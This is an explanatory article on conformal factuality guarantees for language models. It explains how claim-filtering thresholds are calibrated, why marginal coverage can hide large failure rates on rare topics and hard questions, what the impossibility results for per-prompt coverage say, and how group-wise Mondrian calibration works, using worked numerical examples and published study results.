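# Conformal guarantees for language models on rare topics and hard questions

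## What does a conformal guarantee on a language model's answer promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that attaches an error rate to a predictive model's output. It assumes nothing about how the model works, but it needs past cases with known right answers, which it uses to set how cautious the output must be. Language models are an obvious application because they produce true and false statements equally fluently. A conformal method can filter a model's statements to guarantee, for instance, that at least 90% of its answers contain no false claim.

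Coverage is how often the output meets the stated standard, which here means containing no false claims. Whoever sets up the system chooses the error level α, which is the permitted failure rate, and the target coverage is 1 − α. Undercoverage means that actual coverage is below the target.

The guarantee holds on average over the whole mix of prompts, so a system can meet it and still fail most of the time on a topic that few people ask about. This can happen because of how the filter's threshold is set.

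### Claim filtering

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the version that later papers use as their baseline. A language model answers a prompt, and the answer is split into separate claims. A scoring function gives higher scores to claims that are more likely to be true. The filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and the remaining claims are merged back into prose. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the remaining claims. One scoring function was GPT-4's stated confidence in each claim. Another, frequency scoring, sampled five more answers to the same prompt and counted how often they supported the claim.

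That leaves the threshold, which comes from a calibration set: prompts with answers whose claims someone has already checked. Each calibration answer gets a conformity score, the lowest confidence threshold from which upward everything retained in the answer is true. Written out for an answer with claims C₁, C₂, … and a scoring function p:

S = inf { τ : every claim with p(Cⱼ) ≥ τ is true }

For an answer that contains an error, this is the score of its most confident false claim, since the cut has to come above that one. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object to relying on a single worst case. They argue that it ignores the other claims, and that one badly estimated score can raise the threshold and remove many true claims.

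The method sorts the conformity scores of the n calibration answers and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. It then filters new answers at that threshold.

Papers differ on whether a higher score means more confidence or less. From here on, higher scores mean more confidence, and claims at or above the threshold stay. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) use the same convention in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, score uncertainty, so they keep claims at or below the threshold and count the rank from the largest score down. The two procedures are the same except that the sign of the scores is reversed.

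### Nine invented prompts

Suppose a calibration set has nine prompts, claim scores run from 0 to 1, and α = 0.2. The sorted conformity scores are 0.00, 0.12, 0.21, 0.28, 0.35, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.86.

The seventh answer, for example, contained five claims, with scores 0.93, 0.80, 0.58, 0.40 and 0.22, and a checker found the third and fifth to be false. Any threshold above 0.58 removes both false claims, along with the true claim at 0.40. A threshold of 0.58 or lower keeps at least one false claim, so the answer's conformity score is 0.58. The first answer's conformity score is 0.00 because it had no false claims, so even a filter that keeps every claim would be safe for it.

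The rank to look up is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.71, and that is the threshold.

Now someone asks about a bridge in a small town. The model's answer contains five claims: the bridge crosses a river (0.95), it is made of stone (0.88), it opened in 1871 (0.74), its engineer came from Leeds (0.66), and it is the longest in the county (0.31). The filter keeps the first three and deletes the other two. Retention, the share of an answer's claims that survive filtering, is 60%. If the engineer did come from Leeds, the filter has deleted a true claim, which doesn't violate the guarantee. If the bridge opened in 1874, the whole answer counts as a failure, although two of its three remaining claims are true.

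A false claim that ties with the threshold would remain in the answer, because a claim that scores exactly 0.71 stays. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem assumes that no two conformity scores are equal, and in the experiments they added a little random noise to the claim scores to ensure this.

### Why the threshold works

The bridge answer also has a conformity score, though nobody knows it because nobody has checked the claims. With the nine calibration scores, that makes ten.

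Suppose the ten prompts, with their answers and the facts that settle them, were equally likely to come in any order. Then the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. When it is, at most seven calibration scores lie below it, so it is below the eighth smallest calibration score, which is the threshold. The new answer's most confident false claim therefore falls below the threshold, and the filter removes every error. Coverage is thus 80%, which matches the target.

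The same steps work for any n. The new score falls at or below the threshold with probability ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage also stays within 1/(n+1) of the target from above: ten percentage points at most with nine prompts, a tenth of a point with 999. The "+1" in the formula is the new prompt taking its place in the ranking. (With nine prompts and α below 0.1, the formula calls for a tenth smallest score that does not exist, and only deleting everything keeps the promise.)

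The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. It holds even if they are random numbers, and Mohri and Hashimoto included random scoring among their baselines. With a poor scoring function, the method retains fewer claims but still achieves the promised coverage.

The argument does depend on every order being equally likely. This property is called exchangeability, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats it as the foundation of the whole method. Formally, shuffling the sequence must leave its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this, but independence isn't necessary. If a company picks 500 prompts at random from last month's log for checking, then picks one more at random from the rest, those 501 are exchangeable. A prompt from next month's log may not be exchangeable with them,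 since users may start asking about other things.

An engineer can also lose this property, less obviously, by tuning the scoring function on the calibration prompts. The function will then tend to suit those prompts better than new ones, so a new prompt's score no longer has an equal chance of landing at every rank. The standard remedy, split conformal prediction, builds the scoring function from separate data and uses the calibration set only to find the threshold.

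### What counts as a correct answer

Whoever checked the calibration answers decided what counts as true under the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, after they found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced work. They accepted subjective statements and counted unverifiable ones as errors. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee because it contains nothing false. One filtered biography contained only an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine, which also counts as a success.

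Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a looser guarantee, which requires only a chosen fraction of the retained claims to be true, though they found the gains from it to be small. These guarantees cover the list of claims. They also apply to the finished prose only if the merging step neither adds nor drops anything.

The method was tested on 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, real Google search queries and mathematics problems. Each dataset was split at random 1,000 times, with the threshold set on one half and coverage measured on the other. Average coverage was close to the target. On the biographies, only about a quarter of GPT-4's unfiltered answers were free of errors. With very little labelled data, filtering by the frequency score could raise that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims.

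But the close match is an average over a thousand calibration sets. Measured coverage varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that spread must come from measuring on only 25 prompts, and Mohri and Hashimoto expect it to shrink as calibration sets grow. Still, someone who deploys such a system usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. The theorem guarantees coverage of 1 − α on average over draws of both the calibration set and the new prompt, so coverage at a particular threshold may be somewhat higher or lower.

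A method related to claim filtering returns a set of sampled answers meant to contain at least one acceptable one. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate when to stop sampling and which samples to reject. Their guarantee treats the random draw of calibration data separately. With a chosen high probability over that draw, the resulting rule meets its target on new prompts.

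### What an average permits

A conformal guarantee promises marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over the whole mix of prompts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the weakness of this promise with the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of blood-pressure change to expect. Her ranges could be right 95% of the time across all patients but never right for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. They point out that accurate predictions for other people don't reassure a patient about their own.

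The arithmetic for a language model is just as simple. Overall coverage is the sum, over groups of prompts, of each group's share times its coverage. Let 90% of prompts be on familiar subjects, with coverage of 94%, and let 10% be on obscure ones, with coverage of 54%:

0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.846 + 0.054 = 0.90

The system meets its 90% target exactly. An operator who audits 500 typical prompts should expect about 50 failures, which the guarantee allows. About 23 of them will come from the 50 obscure prompts, but the operator can see this only if someone has recorded which prompts were obscure. A user who asks only about obscure topics will get a false claim in nearly half of the answers.

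A group of prompts with share δ contributes δ times its own failure rate to the overall failure rate, which may not exceed α. The group's failure rate can therefore be as high as α/δ, or 100% if that is smaller. At α = 0.1, a group that makes up half of all prompts can fail 20% of the time, and a group that makes up a fifth can fail 50% of the time. A group whose share is no larger than α can fail every time. For example, if 5% of prompts concern a rare disease and every filtered answer about it contains a false claim, overall coverage still reaches 90% if coverage on the remaining prompts is about 94.7%.

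These figures are the extremes that the guarantee allows. Whether a real system comes near them depends on how its conformity scores differ between groups, because a group's coverage is the share of its conformity scores below the common threshold. On familiar subjects, a model's false claims may mostly get low scores, so a threshold of 0.71 exceeds nearly all of them. On obscure subjects, the model may be wrong with more confidence, so that only about half of the answers have their highest-scoring false claim below 0.71. Obscure prompts do little to raise the threshold because they supply only a tenth of the scores used to set it. The filter is also stricter than a 90% target requires for familiar prompts, so it removes more true claims from their answers than necessary.

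Rubashevskii and colleagues produced this pattern on purpose. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write about inventions and landmarks, which they chose because the two categories had substantially different distributions of conformity scores. They calibrated one threshold on both categories together. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for inventions and below it for landmarks. This shows that the mechanism operates in real model output, but because the categories were chosen for their contrast, we can't use the result to estimate how large the gap is on topics that weren't chosen this way.

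## How far does coverage fall on rare topics and hard questions?

Published measurements of the coverage shortfall under a single threshold range from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. Most come from three studies that define failure and group prompts differently. These differences explain much of the range, so averaging the results would make little sense.

### Biographies of little-known people

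The most direct evidence on rare topics comes from Cherian and colleagues. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model judged whether relevant Wikipedia passages supported each claim. They measured how well known each person was by the number of views their Wikipedia page received in January 2023. In each of 200 trials, they set one threshold using 5,890 biographies and measured coverage on 2,500 others.

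Cherian and colleagues counted a biography as a failure only if more than three false claims remained after filtering. They allowed three because their scores didn't predict very well whether a claim was true. With a stricter standard, either the guarantee would have been weak or very little text would have remained.

In the paper, coverage under the single threshold varied with page views. Filtered biographies were substantially less likely to be correct when the person was probably underrepresented in the model's training data. The paper charts the groups' failure rates without stating the values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

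People with 100 to 999 page views made up 19.3% of the dataset, or about 480 test biographies per trial, which is enough to estimate coverage well. People with fewer than 100 views made up only 1.5%, or about 38 per trial. If true coverage in that smallest group were 90%, a sample of 38 would have a standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) of about 5 points. Repeating the trial 200 times reduces this error less than 200 independent samples would, because every trial draws on the same 130 or so people. Even if every biography in this group failed, the overall failure rate would rise by at most 1.5 points.

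Some of the shortfall may come from the fact-checking. Pages that few people visit are probably shorter on average, so more true claims about obscure people could be counted as false because the article doesn't mention them.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, also used biographies, this time written by Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, another small open model. They grouped the biographies by demographic attributes, such as whether the text describes a man or a woman. One biography can belong to several of these groups, whereas Cherian and colleagues used five separate groups based on one feature. Standard calibration again worked well over the whole dataset but not within particular groups. Liu and Wu measure the absolute distance from the target, which counts a group that is safer than promised the same as one that fails too often, so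 their results don't show how much of the error is undercoverage.

### Eight everyday subjects

Rubashevskii and colleagues picked inventions and landmarks for their contrast, but they also ran the experiment with all eight categories. Each model wrote 300 answers per category, and GPT-4o labelled the claims as true or false. In each of 100 random splits, they used 70% of the answers to set a single threshold for all categories and the other 30% to test it, which gives about 90 test answers per category. The table shows each category's average coverage.

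| Category | Mistral 7B, 80% target | Gemma 3 12B, 80% target | Mistral 7B, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 86.1% | 97.8% |
| Books | 84.3% | 86.1% | 96.8% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 75.4% | 97.1% |
| Cities | 79.3% | 86.1% | 94.4% |
| Events | 78.0% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 65.1% | 94.9% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.8% | 90.6% |

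At the 80% target, both models averaged 80% coverage across the eight categories, so the guarantee held. But with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 35% of the filtered answers about artworks still contained a false claim, compared with 12% for movies.

None of these categories is rare, since each supplied an eighth of the calibration answers.

The categories with low coverage also differ by model. Landmarks had the lowest coverage with Mistral but almost exactly met the target with Gemma. Biographies were slightly above the target with Mistral and well below it with Gemma, while cities were below it with Mistral and above it with Gemma. An operator who switches models can't assume that the same topics will have low coverage.

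A topic's name is also a poor predictor of coverage. In a multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, Rubashevskii and colleagues used 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The same threshold gave coverage above the target for professional medicine and below it for clinical knowledge.

A stricter target can shrink the coverage shortfall in points while failures exceed the permitted rate by a larger factor. On landmarks, Mistral's shortfall was 6.7 points at the 80% target and 4.4 points at the 95% target, but its failure rate went from 1.3 times the permitted rate (26.7% against 20%) to 1.9 times (9.4% against 5%). People usually choose a strict target because failures are serious, so the ratio probably matters more to them than the difference in points.

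### Coverage bias and chance

Rubashevskii and colleagues summarise the unevenness across categories as coverage bias, the average absolute difference between each category's coverage and the target. At the 80% target, it was 3.60 percentage points for Mistral and 6.45 for Gemma.

When categories are equally large and overall coverage is on target, the excesses and shortfalls balance, so half of the coverage bias comes from categories whose coverage is above the target. The average also hides the worst case. Gemma's coverage bias is 6.45 points, but its coverage on artworks falls 15 points short of the target.

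Chance could produce a coverage bias of similar size in a single split. If a category has 90 test answers and its true coverage is at the 80% target, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 90), or about 4.2 points. Its measured coverage would then miss the target by about 3.4 points on average, nearly Mistral's coverage bias. The published figures avoid most of this noise because they compare each category's average over 100 splits with the target. Separate thresholds for each category reduced the coverage bias to 0.33 points for Mistral and 0.50 for Gemma, so random splitting can't explain much of the original gap.

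The remaining source of error is chance in which 300 answers were in each category. All 100 splits reuse those answers, so adding splits doesn't reduce it. Treating 300 as the sample size gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. Mistral's shortfall on landmarks is nearly three times that, and Gemma's on artworks is more than six times. Differences of a point or two, such as Mistral's on cities and events, could easily be chance.

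The labels are another source of uncertainty. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims and got an F1 score of 0.898 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as incorrect. Forty claims is about five per category, too few to tell whether GPT-4o makes this mistake more often on artworks than on movies. If it does, some of the gap between the two categories comes from the grading.

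### The lowest of several groups

Worst-group coverage is the lowest coverage measured in any group examined. It is more useful than average coverage to a user asking about a poorly covered topic, but it is biased downward because the lowest measured rate is often partly due to chance.

Suppose eight groups all have true coverage of exactly 80%, with 90 test prompts each. The lowest measured coverage will average about 74%. With 50 such groups it will average about 70%, even though every group's true coverage is still 80%. Comparing worst-group coverage between studies is therefore misleading if the studies used different numbers or sizes of groups. One remedy is to use half of the test prompts to find the worst group and the other half to measure its coverage.

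The bias matters most when the groups have similar coverage. If one group's coverage is far below the rest, that group will have the lowest rate in nearly every sample, so the minimum is a fair estimate of its coverage.

### Trivia and mathematics questions

Ye, Pan and Li (2026) report the largest gaps, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. Instead of filtering claims, they built sets of sampled answers, each of which needs at least one correct answer. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, produced up to 20 answers to each question. A verifier, a separate scoring model, gave each answer a loss, with lower losses for better-looking answers. Their single-threshold baseline keeps every answer whose loss is below a common cutoff.

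To identify hard questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, each question was ranked by how much its sampled answers disagreed and by the highest verifier loss among them. Each question kept the higher of its two ranks, and roughly the top 7.5% formed the hard group. With a 70% target, coverage was 69.5% overall but only 49.3% in the hard group. Coverage on the remaining questions must have been about 71%, so the hard group lowered the average only slightly.

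On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they kept five answers per question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the answers' average verifier loss. The last column of the table below shows the lowest coverage that a fifth of the prompts could have while overall coverage stayed on target. It is based on the fact that a group's failure rate can be at most α divided by the group's share of the prompts.

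| Target | Overall coverage | Worst fifth | Lowest possible for a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 75% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 56.4% | 50% |
| 85% | 83.9% | 27.7% | 25% |
| 80% | 79.6% | 18.5% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the failures are almost as concentrated as they could be given the average coverage. At the 90% target, about nine in ten failures fell in one fifth of the questions, while coverage on the other four fifths averaged about 99%. Picking the lowest of several measured coverages biases the result downward, but that can't explain gaps this large.

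Much of this fall in coverage comes from how the questions are grouped, though. The threshold rejects answers with a high verifier loss, and the questions are grouped by the average verifier loss of their answers. The questions with the highest average loss are therefore bound to have the most answers rejected, whether or not those answers are correct.

Another baseline in the same study returns the same number of top-ranked answers for every question, however high their loss. On GSM8K, one answer was enough. It was correct for 96.4% of all questions and 86.5% of those in the worst group, so the model could solve most problems even in that group. The threshold for a 90% target returned 4.4 answers on average, but its sets contained a correct answer for only 56.4% of questions in the worst group. Bringing overall coverage down to 90% meant rejecting some correct answers, and the rejected ones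 were those with the worst verifier scores.

The comparison is fairer at the 95% target, where both baselines have similar overall coverage. Returning one answer still gave higher coverage in the worst group, at 86.5% against 79.9% for the threshold, although the threshold's figure had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across random splits. Returning one answer also did better when a vision-language model wrote captions for photographs. With a 97% target, the threshold kept 1.84 captions per image on average and reached 85.2% coverage in the worst group, while a single top-ranked caption reached 93.2%.

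Groups defined by their position relative to the threshold will also show low coverage in other settings. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), which mainly studies language models under pressure from other agents, gives two such reference figures for a 90% target. Coverage was 35.5% in a bottom-20% group that straddles the threshold and 23.6% in a bottom-10% group below it.

The TriviaQA result holds up better. With a 75% target, coverage was 74.9% overall and 56.7% in the hard group. Returning one answer per question gave nearly the same figures, 73.4% and 55.9%. The hard group does badly even without a threshold, so most of the gap must come from the difficulty of the questions. The 49.3% figure is lower partly because the 70% target is below what the model achieves with one answer per question, so meeting it meant leaving some questions unanswered.

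Ye and colleagues tried several ways of describing difficulty on TriviaQA and kept the one that gave the best overall results for their own method, which adjusts the threshold to the question. They used the same description to define the hard group on which they measured coverage. Because they selected it this way, another definition might give a smaller gap.

Ye and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each prompt had a known difficulty, so the groups didn't depend on the verifier's scores. With 10,000 test prompts and a 90% target, coverage in the worst of ten groups was 57.4%. Chance explains little of the gap with samples of that size, but the size of the gap follows from their assumptions, because they chose how quickly accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

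These results don't carry over directly to claim filtering. A set of sampled answers can fail because the verifier gives a correct answer a low score, but in claim filtering, low scores at worst lead to an empty answer, which counts as a success. The hard questions for a claim filter are those where the model assigns high confidence to false claims.

### Topic, difficulty and answer length

It is difficult to tell from these studies whether coverage falls because a topic is rare or because a question is hard. A model may do badly on landmarks because its training data contains little about them, or because their descriptions are full of dates and measurements that are easy to get wrong. GSM8K problems can be hard for a small model even though arithmetic is a common topic. Comparing well-known and obscure subjects within each category would help, but none of these studies reports doing so.

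Answer length is another possible cause, because under the strict standard an answer that keeps more claims has more chances to fail. If each remaining claim has a 97% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is fully correct 91% of the time and an answer with eight claims 78% of the time. The single threshold in the eight-category experiment left about four claims per answer on average. If some categories had a higher average, their coverage could be lower even if their individual claims were just as reliable.

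Operators should care which of these explanations is right, because a separate threshold for each topic will do little to improve coverage on obscure landmarks if most of the calibration answers about landmarks concern famous ones.

### Older and smaller models

None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the other language models named here have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. None of the studies found that a single threshold gave even coverage, but most also presented a method for making coverage more even, so the researchers had a reason to choose settings where the problem is easy to see.

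Better models may not have smaller gaps. In the eight-category experiment, Gemma's coverage was more uneven than Mistral's, even though its claims were more accurate. About 14% of Gemma's claims were false, compared with 19% of Mistral's, judging by the random baseline in Rubashevskii and colleagues' comparison of scoring functions. Gemma's coverage may have been more uneven because the scoring function was worse at separating its true claims from its false ones. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

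When a more accurate model replaces an older one, the operator has to recalibrate, and the new threshold will usually be lower. The filter then deletes less, and the overall failure rate returns to about α. The remaining failures will be on topics where the new model still makes confident errors. If the new model's unfiltered answers already meet the target, the filter may delete nothing, and coverage on a rare topic is then the model's accuracy on that topic.

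## Why can no method promise the target rate for every prompt?

The obvious remedy for uneven coverage is to demand the target rate for each prompt separately. This stronger property is pointwise coverage. For claim filtering it requires

P(no retained claim is false | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every possible distribution of the data and almost every prompt x, where X is the new prompt. ("Almost every" means that all the exceptions together have probability zero.) With the prompt fixed, the probability covers only the draw of the calibration set and any randomness in the model's answer, so success on easy prompts can't offset failure on hard ones.

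Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the target rate for every prompt. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that under fairly ordinary conditions, any method with this guarantee, called pointwise coverage, gives almost worthless output.

### What the theorems assume

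The first premise is finite data. The operator has n checked examples and wants the guarantee to hold at that n rather than in the limit as n grows.

The second is that the guarantee must hold without any assumptions about the distribution, however prompts, answers and facts are related. Marginal coverage can meet this requirement if the data are exchangeable, and that is much of its appeal.

The third is that prompts almost never repeat. In the theorems, each prompt has probability zero, so the calibration set has no chance of containing the new prompt.

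Both papers are about prediction sets, which are collections of candidate answers meant to contain the right one. Vovk shows that when the answer comes from a finite list of labels, the set must include each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the set contains at least nine of them on average. When the answer is a number, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. Vovk based his proof on Lei and Wasserman's, which dealt with numerical answers.

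A method that returns every label with probability 1 − α and no label otherwise does just as well, since it has pointwise coverage without using any data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the theorem also rules out a method that gives small sets when the data are well behaved and huge ones only when they are erratic. A method that achieves pointwise coverage for every distribution is uninformative under every distribution in which prompts don't repeat, including the well-behaved ones.

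### Why calibration data can't settle the matter

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that starts with any prompt x and any candidate answer y, however absurd. They alter the source of the data slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε it produces the pair (x, y) and otherwise it behaves as before. Under the altered source, the right answer to x is always y, so pointwise coverage requires the method to include y at least 1 − α of the time.

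But the calibration set almost never shows which source it came from. A set of n examples from the altered source contains no inserted pair with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 99.9% for 1,000 examples and an ε of one in a million. The method must therefore include y almost as often under the original source, and the difference shrinks to zero as ε does. Since y could have been any answer, the method must include each possible answer this often.

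Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, reach the same conclusion from classical statistics. They treat a prediction set as the candidate answers that a hypothesis test fails to reject. A small set with high coverage requires a test that often rejects wrong answers but rarely rejects the right one. A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and attributed to Le Cam limits how much more often a test can reject a false hypothesis than a true one when the data look similar under both. In this problem the data look identical under both, so the test rejects wrong answers no more than α of the time on average.

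### What this means for claim filtering

Cherian and colleagues note that larger prediction sets correspond to smaller filtered outputs. Adapting the proof above shows how much smaller. The adaptation, given below, is not taken from these papers.

In the small-town bridge example, the model made five claims. Suppose one prompt in a million asks this question, the operator has 1,000 calibration prompts, and α = 0.1. Two worlds could differ only in the facts about this bridge, with all five claims true in one and all five false in the other. The calibration set has about a 0.1% chance of containing the bridge prompt. When it doesn't contain that prompt, the filter has the same calibration data, answer and confidence scores in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

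In the world where the claims are false, only an empty answer meets the standard, so the filter must delete everything at least 90% of the time. It must then also delete everything at least 89.9% of the time in the world where all five claims are true. For a prompt with share p of the traffic, the general form is

P(the filter deletes everything) ≥ 1 − α − np.

Strictly speaking, the third premise is false, because prompts are finite strings of text and each one that users might type has some positive probability. The inequality shows that this makes little difference as long as np is small.

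The argument holds even if the five claims about the bridge are unlikely to all be false together, because it needs only one false claim. Suppose that only the opening date is false. The filter must then delete the date at least 90% of the time, even though it has no way to detect that the date is the false claim. The same reasoning applies to each claim, so the filter keeps each one at most about 10% of the time, and average retention is at most about 10%. A filter can match this without using the data by deleting the whole answer at random 90% of the time and leaving it unchanged otherwise.

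Confidence scores help only under an assumption about the distribution. Perhaps nearly every calibration claim that scored above 0.9 was true, and the claim that the bridge crosses a river scored 0.95. That is good evidence about the river only if the score works roughly as well on this bridge as it does elsewhere. Most people would happily assume that it does, but pointwise coverage has to hold without that assumption.

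If no false claims are allowed, a filter can always meet the standard by deleting everything, but the output is worthless. If three false claims are allowed, as in Cherian and colleagues' biographies, the filter can keep any three claims without learning anything about them, which is just as uninformative. A method that outputs a set of sampled answers can similarly return every sample, but even that fails when none of the samples is correct.

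### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. It requires coverage of at least 1 − α within every set of prompts that makes up at least a fraction δ of the total, so coverage can fall below 1 − α only in smaller sets.

Ordinary calibration can meet this requirement if the target is strict enough. A group's failure rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of prompts, so an overall rate of αδ keeps the failure rate at or below α in every group with a share of at least δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the overall failure rate can be at most 0.005, which raises the marginal target from 90% to 99.5%.

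With 1,000 calibration answers, this raises the threshold from the 901st smallest conformity score to the 996th. Only five scores lie at or above the new threshold, so a few labelling mistakes could move it a long way. With fewer than 199 calibration answers, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the filter has to delete everything.

A cleverer method can't do much better, because "every set of prompts" includes sets whose prompts share only the fact that the filter fails on them. Suppose the filter has a fixed threshold and the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If the filter fails on 2% of prompts, those prompts plus any other 3% form a group with a share of 5% and a failure rate of 40%. To keep the failure rate at or below 10% in every such group, the filter can fail on at most 0.5% of prompts overall, which is the 99.5% target again.

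Barber and colleagues prove a more general result for numerical predictions, which also covers methods that use randomness. Let L(q) be the shortest average interval length that achieves marginal coverage q when the distribution is known. If feature values never repeat, any method that protects every group with share δ has an average length of at least the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of

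(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

Each c corresponds to a simple method that, with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), returns an interval calibrated to coverage 1 − cαδ and otherwise returns nothing. Setting c = 1 gives plain calibration at error level αδ. The theorem therefore means that no method beats this family by a useful margin. At α = 0.1, returning nothing some of the time can reduce the length by at most 10%.

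It does not make the intervals any narrower when outcomes are normally distributed around a known mean with the same spread everywhere. The smallest value is then at c = 1, so the intervals must average at least 5.6 standard deviations wide, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary 90% interval.

Real topics usually have lower failure rates than a group assembled from failures. In the eight-category experiment, a 95% marginal target kept Mistral above 90% in every category. Guaranteeing 90% in every possible eighth of the prompts would have required a marginal target of 98.75%. Much of that extra protection would be unnecessary for an operator who cares only about recognisable topics.

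### What the theorems leave open

A method can guarantee the target rate within each of a limited number of groups if the groups are named in advance. Vovk shows how to do this, as do Lei and Wasserman, and Noh and colleagues prove a version for filtering false claims. The impossibility proof above doesn't apply because the calibration set can contain other prompts from the new prompt's group. But the guarantee is an average over each group, so coverage can still be poor on a small part of one.

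Barber and colleagues also studied large families of groups, such as every cluster of similar prompts. They measured a family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n), a modified conformal method gives intervals close to the best of their type. If the family can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, the bound for arbitrary groups applies again, but for a slightly stronger guarantee that must hold for all exchangeable data.

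The second case arises easily with language. Software often represents a prompt as a long vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. A natural cluster is then a ball, meaning everything within some distance of a point. In d dimensions, the family of all balls has VC dimension d + 1. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 calibration prompts, this family is flexible enough for the bad bound to apply, if we treat the vectors as continuous. Using ten dimensions would reduce the VC dimension to 11. But at δ = 0.05, even 100,000 calibration prompts give a δn/log²(n) of only about 38, which is not far above 11. Cherian and colleagues and Ye and colleagues instead restrict the promise to a chosen class of functions of the prompt or its answer.

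Repeated prompts are another exception. Vovk notes that a method can use only the calibration examples with the same prompt as the new one, and that its predictions are useful if there are enough of these examples. At α = 0.1, this takes at least nine checked answers to that exact prompt. A support chatbot might have that many for its most common questions, but its operator could instead write correct answers to those by hand. This exception doesn't help people who ask about obscure subjects.

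Assumptions about the distribution can also restore pointwise coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of linear regression with normally distributed errors of constant variance, where the standard prediction interval has exactly the target coverage at every feature value, even with finite data. This works because the model links outcomes across all feature values. Weaker assumptions can give approximate guarantees. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites work by Zhang and Candès that assumes conformity scores follow a mixture distribution.

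For language models, the natural assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar prompts have similar distributions of conformity scores. This is plausible on the whole, but it can fail when two questions differ only in a name, if one is about a famous bridge and the other about an obscure one. Calibration data can show whether smoothness tends to hold among prompts that someone has checked, but not that it holds at an unchecked prompt.

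Under smoothness and similar conditions, coverage at every point can approach the target as data accumulate. Lei and Wasserman built a method for numerical outcomes that divides the feature space into small cells and guarantees coverage within each cell at any sample size. As the sample grows and the cells shrink, the largest shortfall at any point tends to zero. Vovk's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns exact coverage with a fixed amount of data. But an operator with 1,000 checked answers can't tell from the limit alone how large the shortfall still is. The shortfall depends on how smooth the distribution is, and nobody has measured that smoothness for the prompts people send to language models.

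## How does calibrating by group work?

A filter can guarantee its target rate within each of a few groups named in advance, though not for every individual prompt. The simplest way is to sort the calibration answers by group and compute a separate threshold for each. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The name is a tribute to the painter Piet Mondrian, according to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field.

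### One threshold per topic

Suppose an operator has nine checked answers about films and nine about landmarks, and α = 0.2. The sorted conformity scores are as follows.

| Topic | Conformity scores |
|---|---|
| Films | 0.00, 0.03, 0.09, 0.14, 0.18, 0.24, 0.33, 0.41, 0.62 |
| Landmarks | 0.08, 0.22, 0.37, 0.49, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.91 |

If the operator pools the topics, the threshold is the 16th smallest of the 18 scores (19 × 0.8 = 15.2, rounded up), which is 0.74. All nine film scores are at or below that threshold, but only seven of the nine landmark scores are.

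Calibrating each group separately uses rank 8 in both groups, which gives a threshold of 0.41 for films and 0.83 for landmarks. The answer about the small-town bridge had claims scored 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.31. The pooled threshold keeps three of them, while the landmark threshold also deletes the opening date, leaving two. If an answer about a film had the same five scores, the film threshold would keep four claims instead of three.

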